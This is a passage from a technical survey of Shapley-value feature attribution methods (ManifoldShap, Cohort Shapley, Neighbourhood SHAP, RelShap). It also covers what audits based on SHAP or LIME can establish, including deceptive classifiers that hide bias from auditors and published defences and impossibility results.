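Linearity and efficiency still hold when the value function is restricted to $Z$, although the attributions now add up to the difference between the prediction and the average over $Z$. Two features with equal values get equal credit if the model, the density and the region are all symmetric in them. In the marginal version, the dummy property holds if $Z$ is a box, meaning that each feature has its own allowed range, and the unused feature never leaves its range. But a box that separately allows an age of 25 and 30 years of experience must also allow a 25-year-old with 30 years of experience. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the situations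 for which Taufiq and colleagues designed the method.

They defend this by pointing out that many models agree with $f$ throughout $Z$, and that some of them use the supposedly unused feature. If only behaviour in $Z$ counts, giving that feature zero credit would be misleading. This is the same argument made for conditional values, restricted to the region the analyst has chosen.

### Choosing the region, and the guarantee it brings

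An analyst can define the region as every input whose density exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. Setting the threshold so that the region contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%, gives the smallest region with that share. The analyst can also train a classifier to distinguish real rows from artificially altered ones, or choose a region by hand.

When a density threshold $p(x)>\varepsilon$ defines the region, ManifoldShap is strongly $T$-robust with $T=1/\varepsilon$. It can meet Yeh and colleagues' definition and still explain $f(x)$ because it applies only to inputs inside that region. A lower threshold includes more unusual inputs but weakens the guarantee.

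Taufiq and colleagues also propose a second definition. A value function is strongly $T$-robust on a region $Z'$ if

$$\sup_{x\in Z'}|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\le\delta \quad\text{implies}\quad |v_{f_1}(S)-v_{f_2}(S)|\le T\delta \ \text{ for every } S.$$

ManifoldShap satisfies this with $T=1$ whenever $Z'$ contains $Z$, since an average over $Z$ can't change by more than the largest change in $Z$. The marginal, conditional and joint value functions all fail to satisfy it if some real cases lie outside $Z'$. Suppose 0.1% of cases do, and someone adds 1,000 to the model's predictions for them. The average prediction, which is $v$ of the empty coalition for the marginal and conditional functions, then rises by 1. If the outputs were probabilities, the average could rise by at most 0.001, so this particular failure matters little for classifiers.

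Taufiq and colleagues prove that the distribution ManifoldShap uses is as close to the unrestricted interventional distribution as any distribution confined to $Z$ can be. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The smallest possible distance is the share of spliced inputs outside $Z$, which is 1/2 when only age is known in the salary data. Many other distributions on $Z$ achieve the same distance, so the theorem doesn't single out ManifoldShap.

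### How ManifoldShap performs

In the main simulation, the true model was $x_1$ and the two features had a correlation of 0.85. Taufiq and colleagues then altered the model outside a region with 99.9% of the data by adding $5x_2$ there. They counted how often the second feature got more credit than the first among 500 cases:

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| marginal | 0% | over 50% |
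| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| joint, averaged over baselines | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |

ManifoldShap made a few mistakes on the original model, but on the altered model it made far fewer than marginal values did. The comparison used the original model's marginal values as the correct answers, so conditional values could not score perfectly. The test also favoured ManifoldShap because the altered region was exactly the one it excluded.

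The same caution applies to a test on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The model used only race inside the region and a column correlated with race outside it. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked the other column first. The marginal, conditional and joint values ranked such columns first more often than race.

Two other simulations show that the region's shape affects the attributions. When the correlation between two features rose to 0.99, the region became a thin strip, and the unused feature got about as much credit from ManifoldShap as from conditional values. In data that followed a sine curve, shrinking the region from 100% to 80% of the cases also increased the spread of the unused feature's attributions, and at 80% they were no longer centred on zero. If the data lie exactly on a curve or surface, the method fails because random splices land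 on it with probability zero and the ratio becomes 0/0, so the analyst has to thicken the region first.

### If the classifier is wrong

A density estimate can be poor overall and still put most inputs on the right side of a threshold. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with 50 correlated features and a model that used only the first one for 99.9% of the data. They estimated the density with autoencoders trained for different lengths of time:

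| Density estimate | Mean squared error | ManifoldShap ranks feature 1 first | Joint values rank feature 1 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training rounds | 395.1 | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| 50 training rounds | 220.0 | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| 200 training rounds | 63.7 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| exact density | 0 | 81.0% | 13.1% |

ManifoldShap's results hardly depended on the quality of the density estimate. The joint values did badly even with the exact density, so estimation error wasn't their main problem.

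Errors at the boundary can do more harm when the model's outputs beyond it are extreme. Suppose only age is known in the salary data and the classifier gives the two impossible employees a weight of 0.1 instead of 0. If the model predicts −1,000 for them, as the Boston housing regression did for some spliced houses, $v$ becomes (72.5 − 100)/1.1 = −25 instead of 72.5. The guarantee covers only changes outside the region the classifier accepts, which may differ from the true region. In the loan test by Lee and colleagues, 5.1% of ManifoldShap's coalitions still produced an impossible pair of age and life stage, and ManifoldShap ranked life stage above age for a substantial share of applicants.

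More data doesn't always solve this. For kernel density estimation, which adds up a small bump around each data point, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ with $n$ rows and $d$ features. Having ten times as many rows reduces the error by 78% for two features but only 16% for fifty.

### Real cases and nearby cases

Cohort Shapley avoids spliced inputs altogether. Masayoshi Mase, Art Owen and Benjamin Seiler introduced it in *Explaining Black Box Decisions by Shapley Cohort Refinement* (2019). The analyst decides, for each feature, which values count as similar to those of the case being explained. The cohort $C_S$ contains every observed case that is similar on all the features in $S$, and the value function is the cohort's average prediction:

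$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{i\in C_S} f\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Learning a feature's value narrows the cohort, and the feature gets credit for the resulting change in the average prediction. The method uses only the predictions for existing rows, so an analyst can apply it without access to the model. It also meets Taufiq and colleagues' second definition with $T=1$ on any region that contains all the rows, because every $v(S)$ is an average of outputs for those rows.

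The drawback is that a feature can get credit just because it helps to identify people with high or low predictions. In the salary data, if "similar" means "equal", the cohort values are the conditional ones and age gets 9.33. A strict definition of similarity also brings back the problem of exact matching, where unique values give every feature equal credit. A loose definition leaves part of the prediction unexplained. If everyone within 30 years counts as similar in age and experience, those features never narrow the cohort and get zero. The degree gets 64 − 55 = 9, and the remaining 21 of the graduate's total of 30 is not attributed to any feature, because the final cohort includes younger graduates.

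Neighbourhood SHAP, from *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021), keeps the splicing but gives more weight to background rows near the case. Its weights depend on all features, rather than only the known ones as in Aas and colleagues, so they stay the same for every coalition and an unused feature still gets zero. If the distance $D$ is measured in standard deviations and rows are weighted by $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$ with a bandwidth $\sigma$ of 2, the graduate's experience gets 10.6, the degree 8.7 and age 0. The total is 19.3 instead of 30 because the comparison is now with an average weighted towards similar employees.

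This weighting reduces the influence of impossible inputs but doesn't eliminate it. A narrower bandwidth reduces it further, but also draws the comparison group closer to the case being explained, until there is no difference between them left to explain. Taufiq and colleagues accept the experimental evidence that Neighbourhood SHAP is robust to changes in the model off the manifold, but object that its main aim isn't to measure the causal effect of setting a feature.

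### RelShap

Sometimes the analyst knows exactly which combinations of feature values are impossible. RelShap, which Lee and colleagues published in August 2026, uses rules from the database behind a model's training table. If age determines life stage and an applicant's age is known to be 35, the software fills in "middle" for life stage instead of copying "older" from a 63-year-old. It takes rules from the database's structure and from the query that produced the table, and it searches the data for others. By default, the search covers rules in which one or two features determine another.

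Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect with a feature $X_1$ that takes the values 1 to 8 equally often and a second feature $X_2$ that is half of $X_1$, rounded up. Take the model $x_1+x_2$ and the case (8,4). The average prediction is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, and the model outputs 12. Since $X_1$ determines $X_2$, knowing the first feature gives $v=12$. When only the second is known, they draw the first from all eight values, which gives $v=4.5+4=8.5$. The Shapley values are

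$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\left[(12-7)+(12-8.5)\right]=4.25,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\left[(8.5-7)+(12-12)\right]=0.75.$$

The marginal values are 3.5 and 1.5, so RelShap moves half of the second feature's credit to the feature that determines it. If the model were just $x_2$, RelShap would give each feature 0.75, even though the model doesn't use the first.

This calculation still uses impossible inputs. When $x_2=4$, the first feature can only be 7 or 8, but six of the eight draws have other values. Lee and colleagues' formal definition allows only completions that obey the rules, which would make $v$ equal to 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 when only $x_2$ is known. The attributions would then be 2.75 and 2.25, the same as with the conditional value function. Whether RelShap differs from the conditional value function here depends on whether the software applies the rule in both directions.

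In the loan test, RelShap produced no impossible pairs and always gave age more credit than life stage, however extreme the model's outputs were for impossible applicants. An estimated conditional method produced impossible pairs in 4.8% of coalitions and sometimes ranked life stage first. With exact conditional values, life stage could at most have tied with age, so this is evidence for using an exact rule when one is available. It is not evidence against the conditional value function.

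Another option, RelShap, traces each row back to its source. If only one applicant is 35, knowing the age identifies that person, so RelShap also fills in their employment status and total transactions. But age predicts those values here only because the table is small enough to have a single 35-year-old. If every feature value were unique, each feature would identify the applicant by itself, and all features would get equal credit, as in exact matching.

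Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their search finds some false rules and misses useful ones that have rare exceptions. They let users inspect the rules before applying them. They haven't tested whether people find the resulting explanations more useful.

The rules can also save time. If age determines life stage, the coalitions {age} and {age, life stage} have the same value, so the software needs to compute it only once. On data about suppliers, this cut the time for a Kernel SHAP explanation from 6.5 to 1.8 seconds. But enforcing restrictions on allowed values can be slow. On speed-dating data with 121 features, it raised the time from 46 to 225 seconds.

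### What each method gives up

| Method | Unaffected by impossible inputs | Zero for unused features | Divides the prediction's difference from an average or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| marginal | no | yes | yes |
| exact conditional | yes | no | yes |
| Joint Baseline Shapley | yes, if the density is right | no | no, divides $f\cdot p$ |
| ManifoldShap | yes, if the region is right | not in general | yes, using the average over $Z$ |
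| Cohort Shapley | yes | no | only if the final cohort's average equals the prediction |
| Neighbourhood SHAP | no, but reduces their weight | yes | yes, using a local average |
| RelShap | yes, if the rules are complete and enforced | no | yes |

ManifoldShap is the most useful compromise when the data fill a fairly broad region and the main concern is how the model behaves far outside it. When exact rules connect the features, ManifoldShap can differ only slightly from the conditional value function, and enforcing the rules directly is more reliable than training a classifier to recognise them. An analyst who needs a guarantee that features the model doesn't use get zero attribution has to keep some form of marginal or baseline value function and check separately that the model's outputs on the spliced inputs make sense.

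## What can an audit based on SHAP or LIME establish?

Checking a model's outputs on spliced inputs helps only if the model treats them the same way as real cases, and an auditor examining another company's model can't assume this. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can distinguish such an audit's queries from real cases and give them different outputs, so that the explanation hides a bias that drives its real decisions.

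A model with ten features has 1,024 coalitions, and only two are certain to use real inputs: the full coalition, which is the case being explained, and the empty one, which uses whole rows of background data. The model's outputs for these two determine the total that the attributions add up to, but its outputs for the other 1,022 largely determine how that total is divided among the features.

A clean attribution should reassure an auditor less when more companies conceal a bias. Suppose 20 of 100 lenders use a biased model, and the audit catches exactly those that don't hide it. If half of the 20 hide it, 90 lenders pass and 10 of them are biased, so passing lowers the chance that a lender's model is biased from 20% to about 11%. If all 20 hide it, every lender passes and the chance stays at 20%.

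A large marginal attribution for race is stronger evidence. A feature that the model never uses gets zero, apart from sampling error, so a large attribution shows that the model uses race for at least some inputs, though perhaps only for ones that never occur. A small attribution doesn't show that the model makes no use of race, even if the model wasn't built to fool the audit, as the two networks trained on census data showed.

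### Evidence that does not rely on attributions

An auditor can start by examining a model's decisions on real cases. The studies of defences described below used records of Florida defendants from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Their biased model rated African American defendants as high risk and everyone else as low risk. In one study, the deceptive versions still followed this rule for at least 91% of real cases. A table of decisions by race would have shown this bias without any explanation method.

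Such a table requires a record of each person's race, which a company may not have. The auditor also needs a complete set of decisions, preferably from a source that the company doesn't control. A gap between groups also doesn't show what caused it. Both simulated universities in the earlier example admitted more men, but only one favoured them within departments.

An auditor with the model's code and a working copy can look for parts that treat some inputs separately, and can run the copy without the company seeing the queries. The auditor can also compare the copy's outputs with past decisions to check that it is the model in use. But correlated variables can conceal discrimination even in a completely transparent model, as Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) note in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, citing earlier legal research.

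An auditor who can only query the model should send queries that look like ordinary cases. The auditor can compare two applicants with nearly identical records but different sexes, or change the sex field of one applicant if the resulting record could belong to a real person. In census data, changing "male" to "female" while the relationship field still contains "husband" produces an input that hardly ever occurs. The auditor therefore has to know which values occur together, and conditional attributions require the same knowledge.

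### Detecting and repairing a deceptive explanation

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, designed a defence for an auditor who sees only the model's final decisions. The auditor first collects realistic cases and records the model's decision on each. For every query that LIME or SHAP makes, the method finds the 15 most similar reference cases and checks whether the model treated them in the same way. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is the largest distance to a neighbour with the same decision as the query, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the largest distance to one with a different decision, the score is

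$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}.$$

The score is 1 if all the neighbours received the same decision as the query and 0 if none did. A low score means the decision is surprising for a case of that kind.

To detect deception, the method compares the scores of the explainer's queries with those of real cases that it set aside. The test statistic is the area between the two cumulative distributions, which is in effect the average score of the real cases minus the average score of the queries. The results were:

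| Data | Explainer | Without concealment | With concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| German credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Crime in US communities | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Crime in US communities | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separated the two groups without a mistake. For LIME, the threshold had to be between 0.11 and 0.12, while the scores varied by about 0.01 or 0.02 between runs. Carmichael and Scheirer found these ranges from the results, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know them in advance.

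False alarms could also be more common in practice than in these tests, where the models followed simple rules based on one or two features. An honest neural network can behave erratically on spliced inputs, and the tests don't show how often this would look like deception.

The same scores can help repair an explanation if the method discards low-scoring queries and draws new ones until it has enough. On the COMPAS data, this brought race back among the most important features. For SHAP on the German credit data, a measure of agreement between the explanation and the features the model used was 0.24 without concealment, 0.12 with it and 0.27 after the repair. In one of the LIME tests on the crime data, the repair increased how often race ranked second but not how often it ranked first, although the detection test still flagged the model.

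The repaired numbers aren't ordinary marginal Shapley values. ManifoldShap also restricts the queries to a trusted region, but this repair chooses which queries to count partly from the model's outputs. If a model that wasn't built to deceive the audit produces a strange output for a spliced input, the repair may remove that output too.

The defence doesn't require the training data, and it worked almost as well with a tenth of the COMPAS reference cases. But the auditor's cases have to resemble the ones the model normally receives, and Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that such cases can be expensive or difficult to collect. They didn't test a company that conceals its bias only some of the time, which would be harder to detect.

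### Drawing more realistic queries

Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried to prevent the deception by making the queries more like real cases. They replaced the usual sampling in LIME and SHAP with samples from a data generator, a model that learns the distribution of the training data. They tested three generators, based on an autoencoder, a network of Gaussian units and a forest of random trees. They also tested IME, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method for Shapley values. In most tests, they also used a data generator to prepare the deceptive model, which made the test harder.

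An explanation passed if it ranked the sensitive feature first. The forest was the best generator overall. With either the forest or the Gaussian network, LIME became considerably more reliable on the COMPAS and German credit data, but not on the crime data. The autoencoder made LIME less reliable, perhaps because the autoencoder's settings were poor. SHAP improved less than LIME, perhaps because it still mixes feature values from the generated cases with values from the real one.

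Many of the 100 features in the crime data are shares of the same population, such as the percentages belonging to different ethnic groups, which must add up to 100%. The generators probably failed to learn such strict rules. An auditor who knows the rules could enforce them directly, as RelShap does.

IME was already robust with its original sampling on three datasets. That sampling also combines values from different cases, so the result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee robustness.

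The defence needs data to learn the distribution from, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models. They add that an inspector doesn't have to detect the deception in every case, since a few clear explanations would be enough to raise the alarm. This holds for marginal values that are clearly larger than the sampling error.

### Combining LIME and SHAP

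In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score because the two methods fail differently as a deceptive model gets better at recognising queries. SHAP starts to fail early but gets worse gradually, while LIME works for longer and then fails abruptly. On the COMPAS data, the product worked for about as long as LIME and then declined more gradually.

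The auditor needs nothing beyond what LIME and SHAP already require, but the evidence is limited. Chauhan and colleagues tested the idea on only one dataset, against deceptive models built to fool LIME or SHAP, not the combination, and they say this prevents a fair comparison. They also didn't test whether the product explains models well when they aren't deceptive.

There are reasons to doubt that multiplying LIME and SHAP scores is a useful way to combine them. If LIME gives a feature −0.2 and SHAP gives it −0.3, the product is +0.06, so two negative scores become a positive one. If one method gives race a score of zero, the product is zero whatever score the other method gives. An auditor would learn more by looking at the two explanations separately and investigating any disagreement.

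### What an attribution shows about an honest model

Suppose the company is honest and the auditor can compute every attribution exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution then shows how the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly from its current value. A loan applicant needs to know this to decide whether to raise or lower a feature, and an auditor needs to know it to check whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore.

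Their main theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete (another name for efficient) and linear. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, as do baseline Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Conditional values generally don't when features are correlated, so the theorem doesn't cover them. In the earlier example with the model $x_1$ and a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ got 0.55, where linearity requires 1.

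The theorem also requires that the feature can take a range of values around the current one, and that the background data include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually satisfy this, but linear models don't.

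A model with one feature $t$ shows why the attribution can fail. Let the background values be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let the case be $t=0$, and suppose the user cares about changes of up to 0.2. For any number $\varphi$, take the two models

$$f_{\pm}(t)=\pm t-\frac{\varphi}{0.32}\max(0,\,|t|-0.2).$$

Both models output 0 for the case. The average of $\max(0,|t|-0.2)$ over the background is 0.32, so both models have an average output of $-\varphi$. Completeness therefore gives the feature an attribution of $\varphi$ in both. But within the neighbourhood, one model rises with $t$ and the other falls. Adding features that the models ignore doesn't change this result, because linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature one.

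In general, suppose a user tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart from the attribution alone. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising the first kind, over all models that have it, and the specificity the lowest probability of recognising the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin already achieves 1/2 for both, so no rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

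This result describes the worst case, and the models that a company trains might be easier to interpret, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple models $ax^n-x$, where $a$ has a standard normal distribution. They find that at $x=1$, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope for between 25% and 50% of the models. This range depends on the background data more than their stated conditions suggest. With $n=2$ and background values that have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the signs disagree for 30% of the models, but if every background value is 0.9, they disagree for only 1%.

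The experiments are better evidence about ordinary models. They used five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. For individual features of 20 test cases, the researchers compared the attributions with how the model's output changed when they moved the feature by up to 10% of its range. In almost every test, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

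A marginal attribution compares the prediction with an average over the whole background, so we should expect it to be a poor guide to small changes. The results are a good reason not to use SHAP values as advice to applicants, but they don't show that the values incorrectly divide the difference between the prediction and the average.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover yes-or-no features, including many that auditors care about. If such a feature has a separate additive effect, its marginal attribution determines that effect. In a company where 40% of employees are women, an attribution of −6 for being a woman means that the model predicts 10 less for a woman than for an otherwise identical man, because the attribution is measured against the average over the background rows, 60% of which are men. This calculation fails when the feature interacts with others.

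### Asking the model directly

For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and looking at the output. They give a guarantee for models whose output changes by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. If the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, then $n$ random queries miss it with a probability of

$$\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

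and they never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, a change in output of 0.01 and a distance of 0.05, five queries detect the change 92% of the time. For ten features that change together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 queries.

The auditor must know $L$, so the company usually has to disclose it or prove a limit on it. The queries must also be realistic, since a model designed to deceive auditors could detect unrealistic ones here too. But the question is explicit, and the auditor can work out in advance how many queries answering it will take.

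Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, also conclude that auditors need to know something about the model beforehand. They start with all the models that could have produced a given prediction and keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models are less able, as a group, to fit random labels. By this standard, an exact marginal SHAP explanation is informative about decision trees of small depth but not about decision trees in general.

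They suggest that a developer could disclose how simple or robust the model is, or give explanations that hold for a whole region around the case. Without such additional information, they doubt that explanations of single predictions would be appropriate under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, their example of a right to an explanation.

Their definition of an informative explanation is strict. A nonzero marginal value for race rules out every model that ignores race, which may be what an auditor wants to know. The explanation can still count as uninformative, because the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before. The result also concerns one explanation at a time, while an auditor can collect thousands.

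*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions that involve one group of correlated features. It proposes giving credit to groups instead. An auditor would then compute one attribution for race and the columns that reveal it.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compute exact Shapley values for models with yes-or-no features. They treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely, which makes the features independent. Because the features are independent and the Shapley values are exact, neither correlation nor sampling error causes the problems they find.

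They compare the Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant, and never has to be fixed to keep the prediction or changed to alter it.

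One model outputs 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. For the input (1,1,1,1), it outputs 0. The first three values guarantee this output, and no smaller set does, so the fourth feature is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value of 0.17 is the largest in magnitude, while the other three features get −0.12 each.

The average output over all inputs is 3/16. It doubles to 3/8 when the fourth feature is known to be 1, because the model can output 1 only in that case. The fourth feature should therefore get a positive value if the value measures its effect on the expected output, even though the other three features already determine the output for this input.

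Another of their models shows the opposite problem, which is more worrying for an audit. Suppose a lender approves men with high income and women with high savings. For a woman with both, the attributions are 0.125 for income, 0.375 for savings and 0 for sex. Sex is relevant because it decides which rule the lender applies, and being a woman with high savings is sufficient for approval. Its attribution is 0 because knowing her sex lowers the expected output when only her income is known and raises it by the same amount when only her savings are known, so the two effects cancel.

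An auditor who looked only at this applicant would miss the unequal rule, but for a woman with a high income and low savings, sex gets an attribution of −0.25. Auditors therefore need to compute attributions for many different cases and look at their sizes before averaging, because positive and negative values can also cancel in the average.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist with arbitrarily many features. In a second paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they look for the problem in two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree and 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that predicts whether fruit is ripe. In five other models, the share of such inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

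The counts for the two trees include every conceivable combination of values, so they aren't rates among real patients or fruit. The misrankings can still be large. In one case from the medical tree, the absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) had a Shapley value of −0.14 although it was irrelevant, while vomiting was relevant but had a value of only 0.04. Having petechiae would have guaranteed the same prediction, so their absence lowers the expected output, but it is irrelevant here because the patient's age and vomiting status already settle the prediction.

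### Is this a refutation?

One reply is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things and need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that an irrelevant feature should have no importance, because a person who sees a high value for it will look for the cause of the prediction in the wrong place. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds that tools that approximate the exact Shapley values can't be expected to avoid the problem.

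Their answer is convincing for someone asking what settled one decision, but less so for an auditor asking whether the model uses a feature. In the four-feature example, the value of 0.17 correctly shows that the model uses the fourth feature, which changes the output for anyone who has exactly two of the first three. An explanation that mentioned only relevant features would have left this out.

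*The Explanation Game* (2025), a later paper in the same series, narrows the criticism. It attributes the failures to the usual value function, not to Shapley values themselves, and proposes a different way to compute them. Changing the value function can help. For example, if $v(S)$ is 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, an irrelevant feature never changes $v$ and always gets zero. With this value function, the first three features in the four-feature example get 1/3 each.

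Inputs that never occur are a problem for this value function too. In the earlier example, two features are always equal and the model outputs $x_1$. If the guarantee must hold for every conceivable input, only the first feature is sufficient. If it must hold only for inputs that occur, the second is also sufficient, and each feature gets 1/2 even though the model uses only the first.
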